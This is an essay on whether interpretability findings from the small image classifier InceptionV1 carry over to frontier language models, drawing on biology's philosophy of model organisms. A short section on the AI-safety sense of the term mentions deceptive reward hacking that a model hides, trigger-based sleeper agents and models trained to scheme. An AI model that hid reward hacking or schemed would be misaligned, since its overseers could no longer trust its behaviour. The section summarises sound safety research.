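# When interpretability results from small vision classifiers carry over to frontier language models

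## Small vision classifiers, language models and the meaning of "model organism"

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internal parts. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. A training procedure adjusts these numbers until the outputs are good, so nobody knows in advance what the trained network does between input and output. Researchers did much of the early interpretability work on small image classifiers, above all InceptionV1, which a Google team built in 2014 to sort photographs into categories. People now most want to understand frontier language models, the most capable current models built on predicting text. These are many thousands of times larger than InceptionV1, handle different data and have a different design. Anyone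 who wants to apply a finding from the small networks to the large ones therefore has to judge whether it still holds. Biologists have faced this problem for more than a century when using rats and flies to learn about people.

### From pixels to a label

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1, a network that takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and returns a probability for each of the 1,000 categories in the ImageNet competition. Some categories are as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. The first layer slides 64 filters across the image, each a grid of weights seven pixels square. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products, an operation called convolution. It then replaces negative totals with zero, which gives a map of where each filter's pattern occurs in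 the image. The next layer applies its filters to these maps instead of to pixels, so it responds to combinations of the first layer's patterns, and later layers build on earlier ones in the same way.

Most of the network's layers are in nine "Inception modules", each of which runs filters of several sizes side by side and stacks the results. Pooling steps in between keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so the maps get coarser, going from 112 by 112 positions to 7 by 7. Meanwhile, the number of maps grows from 64 to 1,024. The network then averages each map to a single number, and a last layer of weights converts these 1,024 numbers into scores for the 1,000 categories.

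GoogLeNet has 22 layers with weights. The parameter counts that Szegedy and colleagues list for them add up to about 6.8 million, and the training set held about 1.2 million labelled photographs. An ensemble of seven such networks won the 2014 ImageNet classification competition, with the right label missing from its top five guesses for 6.67% of the test images.

### From tokens to a prediction

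A language model takes text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. The model first swaps each token for a vector, a list of numbers that in a large model runs to thousands of entries or more than ten thousand. That vector is the start of the residual stream, a running total at each token position to which every layer adds its own contribution. If $x$ is the vector at one position, a layer performs two additions (leaving out some rescaling):

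$$x \leftarrow x + \text{attention}(x,\ \text{earlier positions}), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{MLP}(x)$$

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads. A head compares the vector at the current position with itself and with the vectors at earlier positions, then turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. It uses these weights to average the information it extracts from those vectors, and adds the result to the current vector. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) contains the layer's neurons and works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

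A language model's components all add their outputs to the same residual stream, so several can contribute to one computation. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a language model counts characters, found that many attention heads build the internal representation of the count together, because no single component's output varies enough to represent it alone. Even a complete explanation of one head would therefore explain little of the counting.

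InceptionV1 went through one round of training on one task, whereas developers train frontier language models in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. They then train the model further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, in which a person, another model or an automatic check (such as running the code) scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many frontier models also accept images, usually through an extra component that cuts a picture into patches and turns these into vectors that enter the stream beside the text.

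The leading companies no longer publish the dimensions of their best models, so the comparison here uses an older one, OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 25,000 times as many as InceptionV1. It has 96 layers, with 12,288 numbers in the residual stream at each position, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters.

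### Features, circuits and superposition

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from work on InceptionV1 at OpenAI. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) presented this work as a kind of cell biology for networks. A *neuron* is a single unit that computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the previous layer. In a convolutional network, one filter counts as one neuron, even though it produces an activation at every position in the image. By this count, the outputs of InceptionV1's main layers contain about 5,700 neurons, compared with about 4.7 million in GPT-3's MLPs.

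The activations of a layer form a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A *direction* in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, and a single neuron is the simplest case. A *feature* is a property of the input, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear, that the network represents, usually as a direction. A *circuit* is a set of features and the weighted connections between them that carry out a computation. One circuit in the middle of InceptionV1 detects cars by combining evidence of windows at the top of a region with evidence of wheels at the bottom.

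Many neurons do not correspond to one feature. Olah and colleagues describe one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such *polysemantic* neurons make circuits hard to follow, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. Olah and colleagues explain these neurons by *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. In their car circuit, one layer has a neuron dedicated to cars, and the next layer spreads the car feature across neurons that mostly respond to dogs. This is possible because a space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular, so features that seldom occur together can share neurons with little interference.

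A *sparse autoencoder* is an auxiliary network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where each $d_i$ is a direction from a large learned dictionary, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature on this input, $b$ is a constant, and training pushes most of the strengths to zero. The method had its first successes in this role on language models, and Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, took it back to the older network.

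### Curve detectors, a well-supported finding

The best-studied features in InceptionV1 are ten neurons that detect curves in an early layer called 3b. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) is entirely about them. Each neuron responds to a curved line or edge with a radius of around 60 pixels in one preferred orientation, and responds less as the curve rotates away from that orientation. Colour, brightness and texture make little difference. Together the neurons cover the range of orientations, with some gaps. The network learned to detect curves from category labels alone. Some researchers doubted that networks contain features this easy to interpret, so Olah and colleagues assembled seven kinds of evidence that these neurons detect curves.

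Four of the seven compare inputs with activations. In *feature visualization*, a program adjusts the pixels of an image to maximize a neuron's activation. For these neurons it produced curves every time, even when the researchers rewarded it for variety. Because every change to the image was made to excite the neuron, the result is evidence that curves cause the activation, not just that they correlate with it. *Dataset examples* are photographs that excite a neuron to various degrees. Cammarata sorted more than 800 of them by hand without seeing the neuron's activations, and the resulting groups separated cleanly by activation. *Synthetic examples* are drawings of curves with a chosen radius and orientation, and the best of them raised activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. For *joint tuning*, the researchers rotated photographs that excited one neuron. As that neuron stopped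 firing, the neuron tuned to the neighbouring orientation started.

The other three kinds of evidence come from the weights. First, the connections that build a curve detector are arranged along a curve. At each point on it, earlier detectors tuned to a similar orientation excite the curve detector, and those tuned to the opposite orientation inhibit it. Second, the later-layer neurons that take input from curve detectors respond to things that contain curves, such as circles and spirals. Third, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports a small network with weights set by hand, based on the paper's account of the algorithm, in which edges combine into lines and slight curves, and these combine into full curves. On drawn stimuli, the hand-set neurons respond approximately as the trained ones do across a range of radii and orientations.

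In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah wrote that the rebuilt circuit had around 50,000 parameters and lacked the original's robustness to colour and texture. The copy therefore confirms the core of the explanation but doesn't reproduce everything the real neurons do. Shah said the reconstruction was possible because the ten detectors are rotated copies of one design, as are many of the parts that feed them, which cuts the amount to explain by a factor of about 50. Shah left open whether anything in language has a comparable symmetry.

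*Curve Detectors* reports weaknesses in its own evidence. The neuron it examines most closely fires on 11% of the dataset samples, usually weakly. When samples are weighted by the activation they cause, clear and imperfect curves make up 55% of the total. The paper attributes the rest to labelling errors and noise, partly because closer analysis revealed faint curves in many images that the labeller had missed. Tiny changes in a drawn curve can also change the activation by several standard deviations.

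Later work revised this finding. Gorton found further curve features that are not visible in single neurons and that fill gaps between the known orientations. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replaced single directions with small blocks of directions and found one block that stays active for curves of every orientation. As a curve rotates, the block's contribution traces a closed loop. On their account, the ten neurons and Gorton's extra features are slices of this one continuous structure, and the number of slices depends on the tool used to find them. These results still support the claim that InceptionV1 represents the orientation of curves, but they cast doubt on the claim that it does so with a set of separate detectors. A reader who had applied the second claim to another network would have carried over an artefact of the method.

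Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports them in a transformer trained on images. These findings fit the hypothesis that different networks learn the same features.

### Why the work began on images

Images were convenient to study because feature visualization produces pictures, which a person can understand at a glance. Text comes in discrete tokens, which a program cannot adjust by small amounts as it can pixels. Visual neuroscience also had ready-made methods, including tuning curves and artificial stimuli. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues chose curves because they are easy to draw and because curve detectors sit only a few layers from the input, so one can follow every chain of neurons back to the pixels. Even so, they expected the work to take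 a week and it took months.

All of these help explain why the work was feasible, but none is a reason to expect the results to hold in a language model. Biologists choose their animals for similarly mixed reasons, and they have had to work out which of those reasons support which inferences.

### Model organisms in biology

In *Model Organisms*, Ankeny and Leonelli (2020) define model organisms as non-human species that scientists study extensively to understand a range of biological phenomena, in the hope that the results will apply to other organisms, especially more complex ones. Fruit flies, rats and mice became standard laboratory animals early in the twentieth century, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), most of the early research on them concerned basic biological processes. The animals came to represent other species only gradually.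 The term "model organism" spread only in the 1990s, with the Human Genome Project. In 2000 the US National Institutes of Health named eight official model organisms, including the mouse, the zebrafish, a roundworm and baker's yeast, and by 2007 the list had grown to thirteen.

A model organism in this sense comes with inbred strains, stock centres, databases and a community of researchers who know the animal. InceptionV1 has acquired a little of this, and its researchers also need to work on identical copies. Before starting work, Gorton compared a copy of the network in newer software with the original and found small differences in one type of layer that significantly changed the network's behaviour.

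How far a result carries over depends on how the model organism is used. The biologist Jessica Bolker distinguishes surrogates from exemplars, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts her distinction. A *surrogate* substitutes for one particular target, as a mouse does for a human patient in a drug trial. It has to respond to the treatment as the patient would, and its other differences from people matter only if they change that response. An *exemplar* represents a whole class, as the zebrafish does for the embryonic development of vertebrates. It doesn't have to match any one species in every detail, but the feature under study has to be typical of the class, and one species is a small sample.

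A *Krogh organism* is named after the physiologist August Krogh, who observed in 1929 that for many problems there is some animal in which they are most convenient to study. Krogh studied lungs in the tortoise, whose windpipe divides high in the neck, so an experimenter can work on each lung separately. Physiologists later chose the squid because its giant nerve fibre is big enough for electrodes. Researchers often choose such an animal for an extreme trait, so findings from it usually don't justify generalising to other animals on their own.

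InceptionV1 can fill any of these roles. It is a surrogate when someone deletes one of its features to predict the effect of a similar deletion in a frontier model. Olah and colleagues used it as an exemplar when they took their examples from this one network and proposed that features are the basic unit of neural networks in general. The study of curve detectors looks most like Krogh's tortoise, a case chosen because its mechanism is easy to see.

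The philosopher Hardalupas has argued that deep networks in general belong with the Krogh organisms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument is about networks as models of human and animal minds. One of its main grounds is that networks and animals share no evolutionary history, so there is no principled way to say which creatures a result should extend to. The argument does not settle whether one neural network can stand for another, because two networks are more alike than a network and a brain. Even for living species, which do share ancestry, Ankeny and Leonelli hold that extending a result to a new species needs empirical justification each time.

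### The AI-safety sense

In AI safety, however, "model organism" usually means a model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave in a chosen way, so that they can study the misbehaviour and test remedies. This usage owes much to a 2023 post, *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, which ranks possible demonstrations by how naturally the bad behaviour arises. One of its examples is deceptive reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score by a trick and hides the fact. This behaviour is weaker evidence of danger when the set-up makes the trick easy than when it appears after ordinary training. The most alarming result would be a model that still does it after training designed to prevent it.

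*Three types of model organism* sorts existing examples by purpose. Some researchers build a worst case, such as a "sleeper agent" that behaves well until a trigger appears, to stress-test a safety technique. Others create the phenomenon of interest directly, for instance by training a model to scheme. The third type, which the post calls natural, shows a failure emerging from a realistic training process.

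The nearest biological counterpart to a model deliberately built with a fault is a strain of mouse bred to develop tumours. The mouse's tumours may not resemble the ones people get, and the fault implanted in a sleeper agent may likewise not resemble one that would arise on its own. A sleeper agent is often a language model, so applying the results to other language models need not involve a leap from vision to language. InceptionV1's curve detectors arose in ordinary training, so the doubt there is instead whether the network is too different from frontier language models for the results to carry over.

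Whether a result from a small vision classifier is valid therefore depends on the claim, the target and the intended use, so a question such as "is InceptionV1 a good model of a frontier language model?" has no answer as it stands. A frontier model that accepts images might well contain curve detectors, but knowing that would not help much in understanding how it represents a legal argument. Both networks might store features as directions yet have completely different features. The seven tests might work for a feature of language even if no particular finding carries over. The intended use matters because a hunch good enough to choose the next experiment may be far too weak to support a decision to release a model.

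## Stating the claim and comparing the two networks stage by stage

A transfer claim is a statement that a named finding or method, established in one network (the source), also holds or works in another (the target). "InceptionV1 teaches us how language models work" is too loose to be a transfer claim, because no result in a language model could contradict it. A testable claim specifies what carries over, how strong the claim is, which target it concerns, and how far the target may depart from the source before the claim counts as false.

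Either a finding or a method can carry over, and each can do so without the other. Findings also differ in how much they claim. The weakest claim is that something exists in the target network, because a patient search through millions of neurons will turn up an instance of almost anything. Claiming that it is common requires a fair sample. A claim about how it works requires the two networks to share the same computation, not just the same response. A claim that an intervention will succeed, such as that deleting a feature will remove a behaviour, also depends on everything else in the network that affects the behaviour.

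A loose claim can hold despite differences that would make a precise one false. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*, a philosophical study of drug research, argues that claims about the direction of an effect can hold across greater differences between species than claims about its size or timing. Claims about single components likewise require less similarity than claims about the whole organism. For example, researchers used yeast to study how statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, affect cells. Yeast has no blood, but it shares with people much of the chemical pathway that statins block. The yeast cells responded by switching on more of the pathway's genes, as did human cell cultures, but researchers could not have used yeast to predict how many heart attacks a statin prevents.

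InceptionV1 has to tell apart about a hundred breeds of dog. Olah and colleagues found that over three layers it keeps two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. The claim that frontier language models "work the same way" could mean any of the following.

| Version of the claim | What would count against it | Prospects before any test |
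|---|---|---|
| The part of a named model that handles images has separate features for left-facing and right-facing dog heads | Mirrored photographs reveal only features that respond equally to both | Good, because the inputs are of the same kind |
| In text, the model has at least one feature that merges two separately detected cases, such as a date in words and a date in digits | A thorough search finds none | Very good, but the claim asserts little |
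| Most features that ignore such differences of form arise this way | Fewer than half of a random sample do | Unknown, because one circuit gives no rate |
| The separate pathways inhibit each other | Activating one leaves the other unchanged | Doubtful, because a sentence can contain both forms of a date, while one head faces one way |
| Deleting one pathway stops the model recognising that form and spares the other | Recognition of the deleted form falls by less than a stated amount, or the other form suffers too | Poor, because even InceptionV1 has more direct routes from eyes and snouts to the later head detectors |

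### Simple induction and the extrapolator's circle

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel gave the problem behind all these versions its usual name, the problem of extrapolation. Researchers establish a causal relationship in one population and want to know whether it holds in another that differs in ways likely to matter. The easiest policy is *simple induction*, assuming that the result carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. Olah and colleagues came close to this when they wrote that they believed the claims they had illustrated from InceptionV1 "hold generally", though they called their evidence from other networks anecdotal.

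In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott points out that simple induction permits the most extrapolation when we know the least about two systems, because we then have the fewest reasons for doubt. It also offers no guidance once we find a difference, and large differences between a small vision classifier and a language model are obvious from the start.

A researcher would therefore like to know that the target has the same mechanism as the source, but checking this runs into a problem Steel calls the *extrapolator's circle*. Suppose that in the source $X$ causes $Y$ by way of $Z$. To check that the target has the same mechanism, the researcher could establish that $X$ affects $Z$ and $Z$ affects $Y$ there. But as Khosrowi (2019) observes in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, the researcher would then already know that $X$ affects $Y$ in the target and would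 not need the source. A useful method has to work with partial knowledge of the target that is too limited to give the answer by itself. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper on animal research, adds that the method also has to justify extrapolation when the two systems differ in causally relevant ways, since they nearly always do.

Steel's proposed solution is *comparative process tracing*. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the source, step by step. They then compare source and target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in a way that would change the result. Often they can reduce the number of comparisons further by checking a *bottleneck*, a late stage through which any influence on the outcome has to pass. In Khosrowi's version of the argument, if a change in the cause produces the expected change at the bottleneck in the target, then either the earlier stages match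 or their differences don't block the effect. In both cases, researchers can leave those stages unexamined.

### Rats, mice and aflatoxin

Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison that moulds produce in food. It causes liver cancer in rats but almost never in adult mice. Liver cancer was also more frequent among people exposed to it, but many of them had hepatitis B, another major cause of liver cancer. Feeding the poison to volunteers would have been unethical, so researchers had to find out in other ways whether people respond to it like rats or like mice.

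The liver processes aflatoxin in two phases. In phase I, enzymes convert it into an epoxide, a highly reactive molecule that causes most of the damage. In phase II, other enzymes attach a second molecule to the epoxide and make it harmless. Any epoxide that is not neutralized in phase II can bind to guanine, one of the four bases of DNA, and form a lump called an adduct. The cell may then miscopy its DNA at that point, and some of the resulting mutations lead to tumours.

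| Stage | Mouse | Rat | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I: conversion to the epoxide | Yes, faster than in the rat | Yes | Yes |
| Phase II: removal of the epoxide | Very effective | Weak unless a drug boosts it | Weak |
| DNA damage | Little epoxide left to cause it | Adducts at guanine, then mutations | Adducts, and a characteristic mutation in liver tumours |
| Liver cancer | Almost none in adults | Frequent | The relationship in doubt |

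Judging by phase I alone, mice would seem to be in at least as much danger as rats. The decisive difference is in phase II. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) attributes the mouse's resistance largely or entirely to one enzyme. The mouse's liver makes this enzyme all the time, and it binds the epoxide strongly. Rats have an enzyme that can do the same job but make little of it. When experimenters gave rats drugs such as oltipraz that raise its production, the rats became resistant too. This is good evidence that phase II controls the outcome, because the cancers changed when the experimenters changed that stage.

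People resemble rats in phase II, and evidence from the later stages also suggests a resemblance. Human liver tumours from exposed populations often carry a particular guanine-to-thymine mutation in the gene TP53, the kind of change aflatoxin causes in rats. Steel concluded that the rat was the better guide. Human cells had more adducts than rat cells, so Trott suggests treating the effect in rats as a lower bound for the effect in people. But Trott notes that the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells in living animals, which weakens the comparison.

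An intervention also carried over, at least partly. According to IARC, clinical trials of oltipraz in China agreed with animal studies in showing that changing aflatoxin metabolism can reduce DNA adducts. Adducts are an intermediate stage, so a claim about preventing cancer would have needed further evidence.

### Objections to relying on mechanisms

In *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013) argue that Steel's example is still circular. To show that people and rats share phase I, Steel cites a study that included people, and he does the same for phase II. They say these human studies make the rat study redundant.

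This objection is too strong for aflatoxin. The human studies measured enzymes, adducts and mutations, but none deliberately exposed people to the poison and waited for tumours. In one experiment that IARC describes, three volunteers swallowed 30 billionths of a gram, which was enough to trace how the body absorbs and excretes aflatoxin but not to show whether it causes cancer. The experimental evidence linking exposure to tumours came from rats. The objection holds when a study of the target measures the final outcome directly, which is often easy with neural networks.

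Howick and colleagues also doubt that researchers know mechanisms well enough to pick the right stages. After a heart attack, extra heartbeats seemed to lead to sudden death, so doctors gave drugs that suppressed them. A trial with 1,827 patients found that 4.5% of those on either of two of these drugs had died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% on placebo. The drugs did harm through a mechanism nobody had suspected, so the comparison would have wrongly reassured anyone who had treated the extra heartbeats as a bottleneck.

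Two systems can share a mechanism and still behave differently if the target has another mechanism that alters the result, a problem known as *masking*. Before the 2006 trial of TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells, researchers tested it on monkeys whose receptor for the drug matched the human one. Six volunteers then received one five-hundredth of the dose that had been safe in monkeys and had catastrophic immune reactions. One proposed explanation is that a type of human immune cell carries the receptor, while the equivalent monkey cell doesn't.

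*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* replies that these worries apply most to outcomes in a whole organism and much less to claims about components. It also recommends testing an effect in several dissimilar species. An effect that appears in all of them is unlikely to depend on the oddities of one. If it is absent in some, those cases help researchers find mechanisms that mask it.

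Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021), in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, distinguish between blocking an extrapolation and justifying one. A single relevant difference is enough to block an extrapolation, and researchers can find one without understanding everything else. To justify an extrapolation, they would need to compare nearly all the stages that might differ, and they can rarely list them all. Comparative process tracing is therefore much better at rejecting transfer claims than at confirming them.

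Rejecting a transfer claim removes the support that the source gave, but it doesn't show that the finding is false in the target. Compactin, the first statin, had almost no effect on cholesterol in rats because their livers responded by making more of the enzyme that the drug blocks. Its developer nearly abandoned it, but it worked in dogs and monkeys, and statins are now standard treatment for people. Similarly, an interpretability method that fails on InceptionV1 may still work on a language model if the failure comes from something peculiar to InceptionV1.

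### Where the two kinds of network differ

Khosrowi separates three levels at which populations can differ: the values of their variables, how strongly one variable affects another, and which variables affect which. Two copies of InceptionV1 trained from different random starting weights have the same layout but differ in the strengths of their connections. InceptionV1 and a transformer also differ in layout, so no numerical correction can convert a measurement in one into a prediction for the other. But their differences threaten some claims more than others.

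**Pixels and tokens.** Pixel values can change by small amounts, but tokens are discrete. This affects methods that adjust the input gradually and findings about how a response fades as the input changes smoothly. It matters much less for methods that start from activations, which are continuous in both networks.

**Convolution and attention.** InceptionV1's connections are the same for every image, so a researcher can read a circuit directly from the weights. In a language model, attention recomputes the links between positions for each text, and the residual stream lets each layer use the output of any earlier layer. Claims about mechanisms may therefore not carry over, and neither may methods that explain a neuron by its connections to the previous layer. These differences are a weaker reason to doubt that a given feature exists, because different mechanisms can compute the same property.

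**Labels and next-token prediction.** InceptionV1 can discard any information that doesn't help it choose a label, while a language model has to predict text on any subject and then goes through further training. Claims about which features exist and how common they are depend heavily on this difference. For example, InceptionV1 devotes many neurons to dogs because its labels include so many breeds. Some behaviours of language models, such as refusing a request, have no counterpart in InceptionV1 to extrapolate from.

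Interventions are also riskier in a language model than in InceptionV1, which produces a single output for each image. Each token a language model produces becomes part of its next input, so a small change can grow over a long answer, or the model can correct it a sentence later.

Scale most directly affects claims about completeness and the labor a method requires. At one hour per neuron, a person could inspect InceptionV1's main layers in about three working years, while GPT-3's MLPs would take more than two thousand. A method that depends on human inspection can therefore work on any single neuron in the larger network and still be useless for describing the whole network. Scale also makes prevalence hard to predict, since a larger network can represent features that a smaller one lacks room for.

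### Families of rotated detectors

The ten curve detectors of InceptionV1 are rotated copies of one design, and this finding is a good test for the method because its explanation seems to depend so heavily on images. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe many such families. A function $f$ is *equivariant* under a set of transformations if, for every transformation $g$ in the set and every input $x$,

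$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

In words, transforming the input and then applying the function gives the same result as applying the function and then transforming its output. For the curve detectors, $x$ is the image around some point and $f(x)$ is the list of their ten activations there. If $g$ rotates the image by a tenth of a circle, each activation moves to the next place in the list. This holds only approximately in the real network, and some families are missing members.

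The weights have the same symmetry. If $T$ replaces each neuron with its transformed counterpart, then approximately

$$W_{a \to b} = W_{T(a) \to T(b)}$$

so the connection between two neurons depends on how they are related, for instance on the angle between their preferred orientations. The spatial pattern of the weights rotates along with the neurons.

Besides rotated copies of features, the network has circle detectors at many sizes, with small ones in early layers and large ones later, and detectors for the same pattern in different hues. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and mirrored pairs, such as detectors for dog snouts facing left and right, become more common. A plausible reason is that edges and curves occur at every angle in photographs, while dogs face both ways but are seldom upside down.

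Convolution accounts only for translation symmetry, because a filter that slides across the image needs no separate copies for different positions. InceptionV1 learned the rotated copies in these families during training, although nothing in its design requires them.

Evidence from other architectures also suggests that convolution is not essential. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured how closely trained image networks respect such symmetries and found that transformers can be more equivariant than convolutional networks. This finding would therefore probably still hold after the switch from convolution to attention. The stage to compare is the first one, the symmetry of the data.

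*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti et al., 2026) supports this indirectly by proving that if a network's overall function is equivariant, then some choice of weights gives the same function with every layer equivariant too. The proof assumes that the function determines the weights in a suitable sense, which other researchers have established for a large class of networks. The theorem covers symmetries in general, not just those of images. But it does not directly explain the curve detectors, because it requires the whole function to be equivariant, and InceptionV1 as a whole has no exact rotational symmetry.

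The claim that a network contains rotated families of features is plausible for the part of a frontier model that handles images, but it fails for words because text has no orientation. A more general claim could also hold for text, namely that where the data have a symmetry that the task respects, the network learns families of transformed features with matching weights. The days of the week are one possible example. If every day in a question moves forward by one, the correct answer often does too, which gives a cycle of seven much like the curve detectors' cycle of ten. Variable names are another possible example. Renaming a variable throughout a program doesn't change what the program does, so the model's prediction should change only in the name.

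Perfect symmetry in the model's answers would not show that it contains a family of features. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues note that a network can be equivariant in many ways without transformed copies of neurons. For variable names, an attention head can copy whichever name appeared earlier, so one mechanism can handle all names without a family of features. Days of the week are a better candidate for such a family, since there are only seven and their order matters.

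The general version is therefore a hypothesis worth testing. The only direct support from InceptionV1 is that training can produce such families from images. To test the hypothesis on days of the week, researchers could find features that respond to particular days, shift the days in the input, and check whether the activity moves to the next feature in the cycle and whether the weights match. If the features had unrelated connections, the claim would be false for days of the week, even if the model answered questions about them well.

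### When the target can be recorded, and when it cannot

If a language model's weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can record every activation, change any of them and run the model again. Medical researchers can do nothing comparable with people. Trott presents the circle as a dilemma, in which extrapolating without a test in the target lacks a basis, but running that test seems to make the source pointless. The second half is mostly right for an open network, because once a researcher has tested a claim directly in the target, the result from InceptionV1 adds little evidence.

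A finding from a small network can still save work by suggesting what to look for in the large one and which experiment would settle the matter. Researchers can record everything a network does without being able to explain it. They needed months to explain ten curve detectors, even though they could see every activation. The circle is less of a constraint here because the obstacle is the work of understanding the large network, not a lack of access to it.

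With open networks, we can also answer part of the objection about hidden routes. In a standard transformer, later layers receive only the residual-stream vectors that earlier layers have produced at the positions so far, so together those vectors form a bottleneck that nothing can bypass. But a comparison at a late bottleneck supports only the claim that a cause has its effect in both networks. The networks could reach similar results there by unrelated computations, so claiming a shared mechanism requires comparing the earlier stages too.

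When a company keeps its model's weights private, outsiders see little more than the answers, and the circle constrains them much as it does researchers in medicine. Khosrowi's distinction between two kinds of extrapolation shows how much. In *attributive* extrapolation, the cause and effect have both occurred in the target, and we want to know whether one produced the other, as with aflatoxin and liver cancer. In *predictive* extrapolation, nobody has yet tried the intervention in the target. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region. Observational data from another region that has never had bed nets can't show whether people there would sleep under them or use them for fishing.

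An outsider who wants to know whether deleting a feature would stop a certain behavior in a closed model faces the predictive kind. The model's ordinary answers don't show the effect of a deletion that nobody has made. The outsider can delete the feature in an open-weight model of similar design, much as researchers studied human cells in a dish, but then has to argue that the open model resembles the closed one at the stages that matter. The company that developed the closed model can run the experiment on it directly. But Pérez-González and Iranzo point out that sometimes the target population does not exist yet, and the company also has to extrapolate when the target is a model that nobody has trained.

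## What shared ancestry can and cannot justify

Palaeontologists face a harder version of this problem because the animals they study are extinct. Hearts and muscles rarely fossilise, so most claims about a dinosaur's soft parts start from living animals. The standard method is *phylogenetic bracketing*, which infers an unobserved trait of one organism from relatives that branch off on either side of it in the family tree. InceptionV1 and a frontier language model are relatives of a sort, because both are layered networks trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to weights to reduce errors. No interpretability study appears to have applied bracketing to networks.

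### A dinosaur between birds and crocodiles

*The Extant Phylogenetic Bracket* (Witmer, 1995) set out the method for fossils with living relatives. The closest living relatives of *Tyrannosaurus* are birds, and the next closest are crocodiles and their kin. The crocodile line split off first, so the last common ancestor of birds and crocodiles was also an ancestor of *Tyrannosaurus*. Birds and crocodiles both have four-chambered hearts, so their common ancestor probably had one too, and *Tyrannosaurus* probably inherited it.

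The argument works because offspring resemble their parents, and because biologists prefer the history that needs the fewest changes, a rule known as parsimony. Palaeontology Online's *Phylogenetic bracketing* notes that if two related species both have legs, the alternative to a legged ancestor is that legs evolved more than once. Similarly, if birds and crocodiles both have a trait, assuming *Tyrannosaurus* had it too requires no change since the common ancestor, while assuming it didn't requires at least one loss. If birds have the trait and crocodiles lack it, the two possibilities tie, because the trait could have arisen once either before or after the bird line separated from *Tyrannosaurus*.

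When the evidence from ancestry is evenly split, bones can settle the question. A muscle pulls on the bone it is attached to and can leave a scar, which palaeontologists call an osteological correlate. According to *The Articulation of Sauropod Necks*, such a trace has to occur reliably alongside the soft trait in living animals, and the two should be causally connected. Some muscles leave no visible mark, so a smooth bone doesn't prove that a muscle was absent.

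Witmer graded inferences by how many of the two relatives have the trait, and added a prime mark when the fossil shows no trace of it.

| Level | Relatives with the trait | Trace in the fossil | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Both | Yes | Eyeballs in *Tyrannosaurus*, which has eye sockets |
| I′ | Both | No | A four-chambered heart in *Tyrannosaurus* |
| II | One | Yes | Air sacs in the bones of *Tyrannosaurus*, as in birds |
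| II′ | One | No | Warm blood in *Tyrannosaurus*, as in birds |
| III | Neither | Yes | Horns on *Triceratops* |
| III′ | Neither | No | Live birth in the long-necked *Apatosaurus* |

Confidence falls from level I to level III, and each primed level is weaker than its unprimed partner, but it is unclear whether I′ is weaker than II. A good trace can support a confident inference even when living relatives lack the trait. For example, no bird or crocodile has horns, but nobody doubts that *Triceratops* did, because the bone is preserved.

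The evidence on each side of a bracket can be thin. *Arthrological reconstructions of the pterosaur neck* used bracketing to work out how the neck joints of these flying reptiles fitted together. Its first-hand evidence came from seventeen dissected birds for the bird side and one caiman for the crocodile side.

### When the bracket misleads

Palaeontologists used to reconstruct dinosaur muscles from crocodiles alone, assuming that both groups had kept the ancestral anatomy. *Forelimb musculature and osteological correlates in Sauropodomorpha (Dinosauria, Saurischia)* recounts that later researchers judged this assumption largely inappropriate and added birds, with lizards and turtles as more distant checks. With only one relative to examine, researchers cannot tell which of its traits are ancestral and which evolved later in its own lineage.

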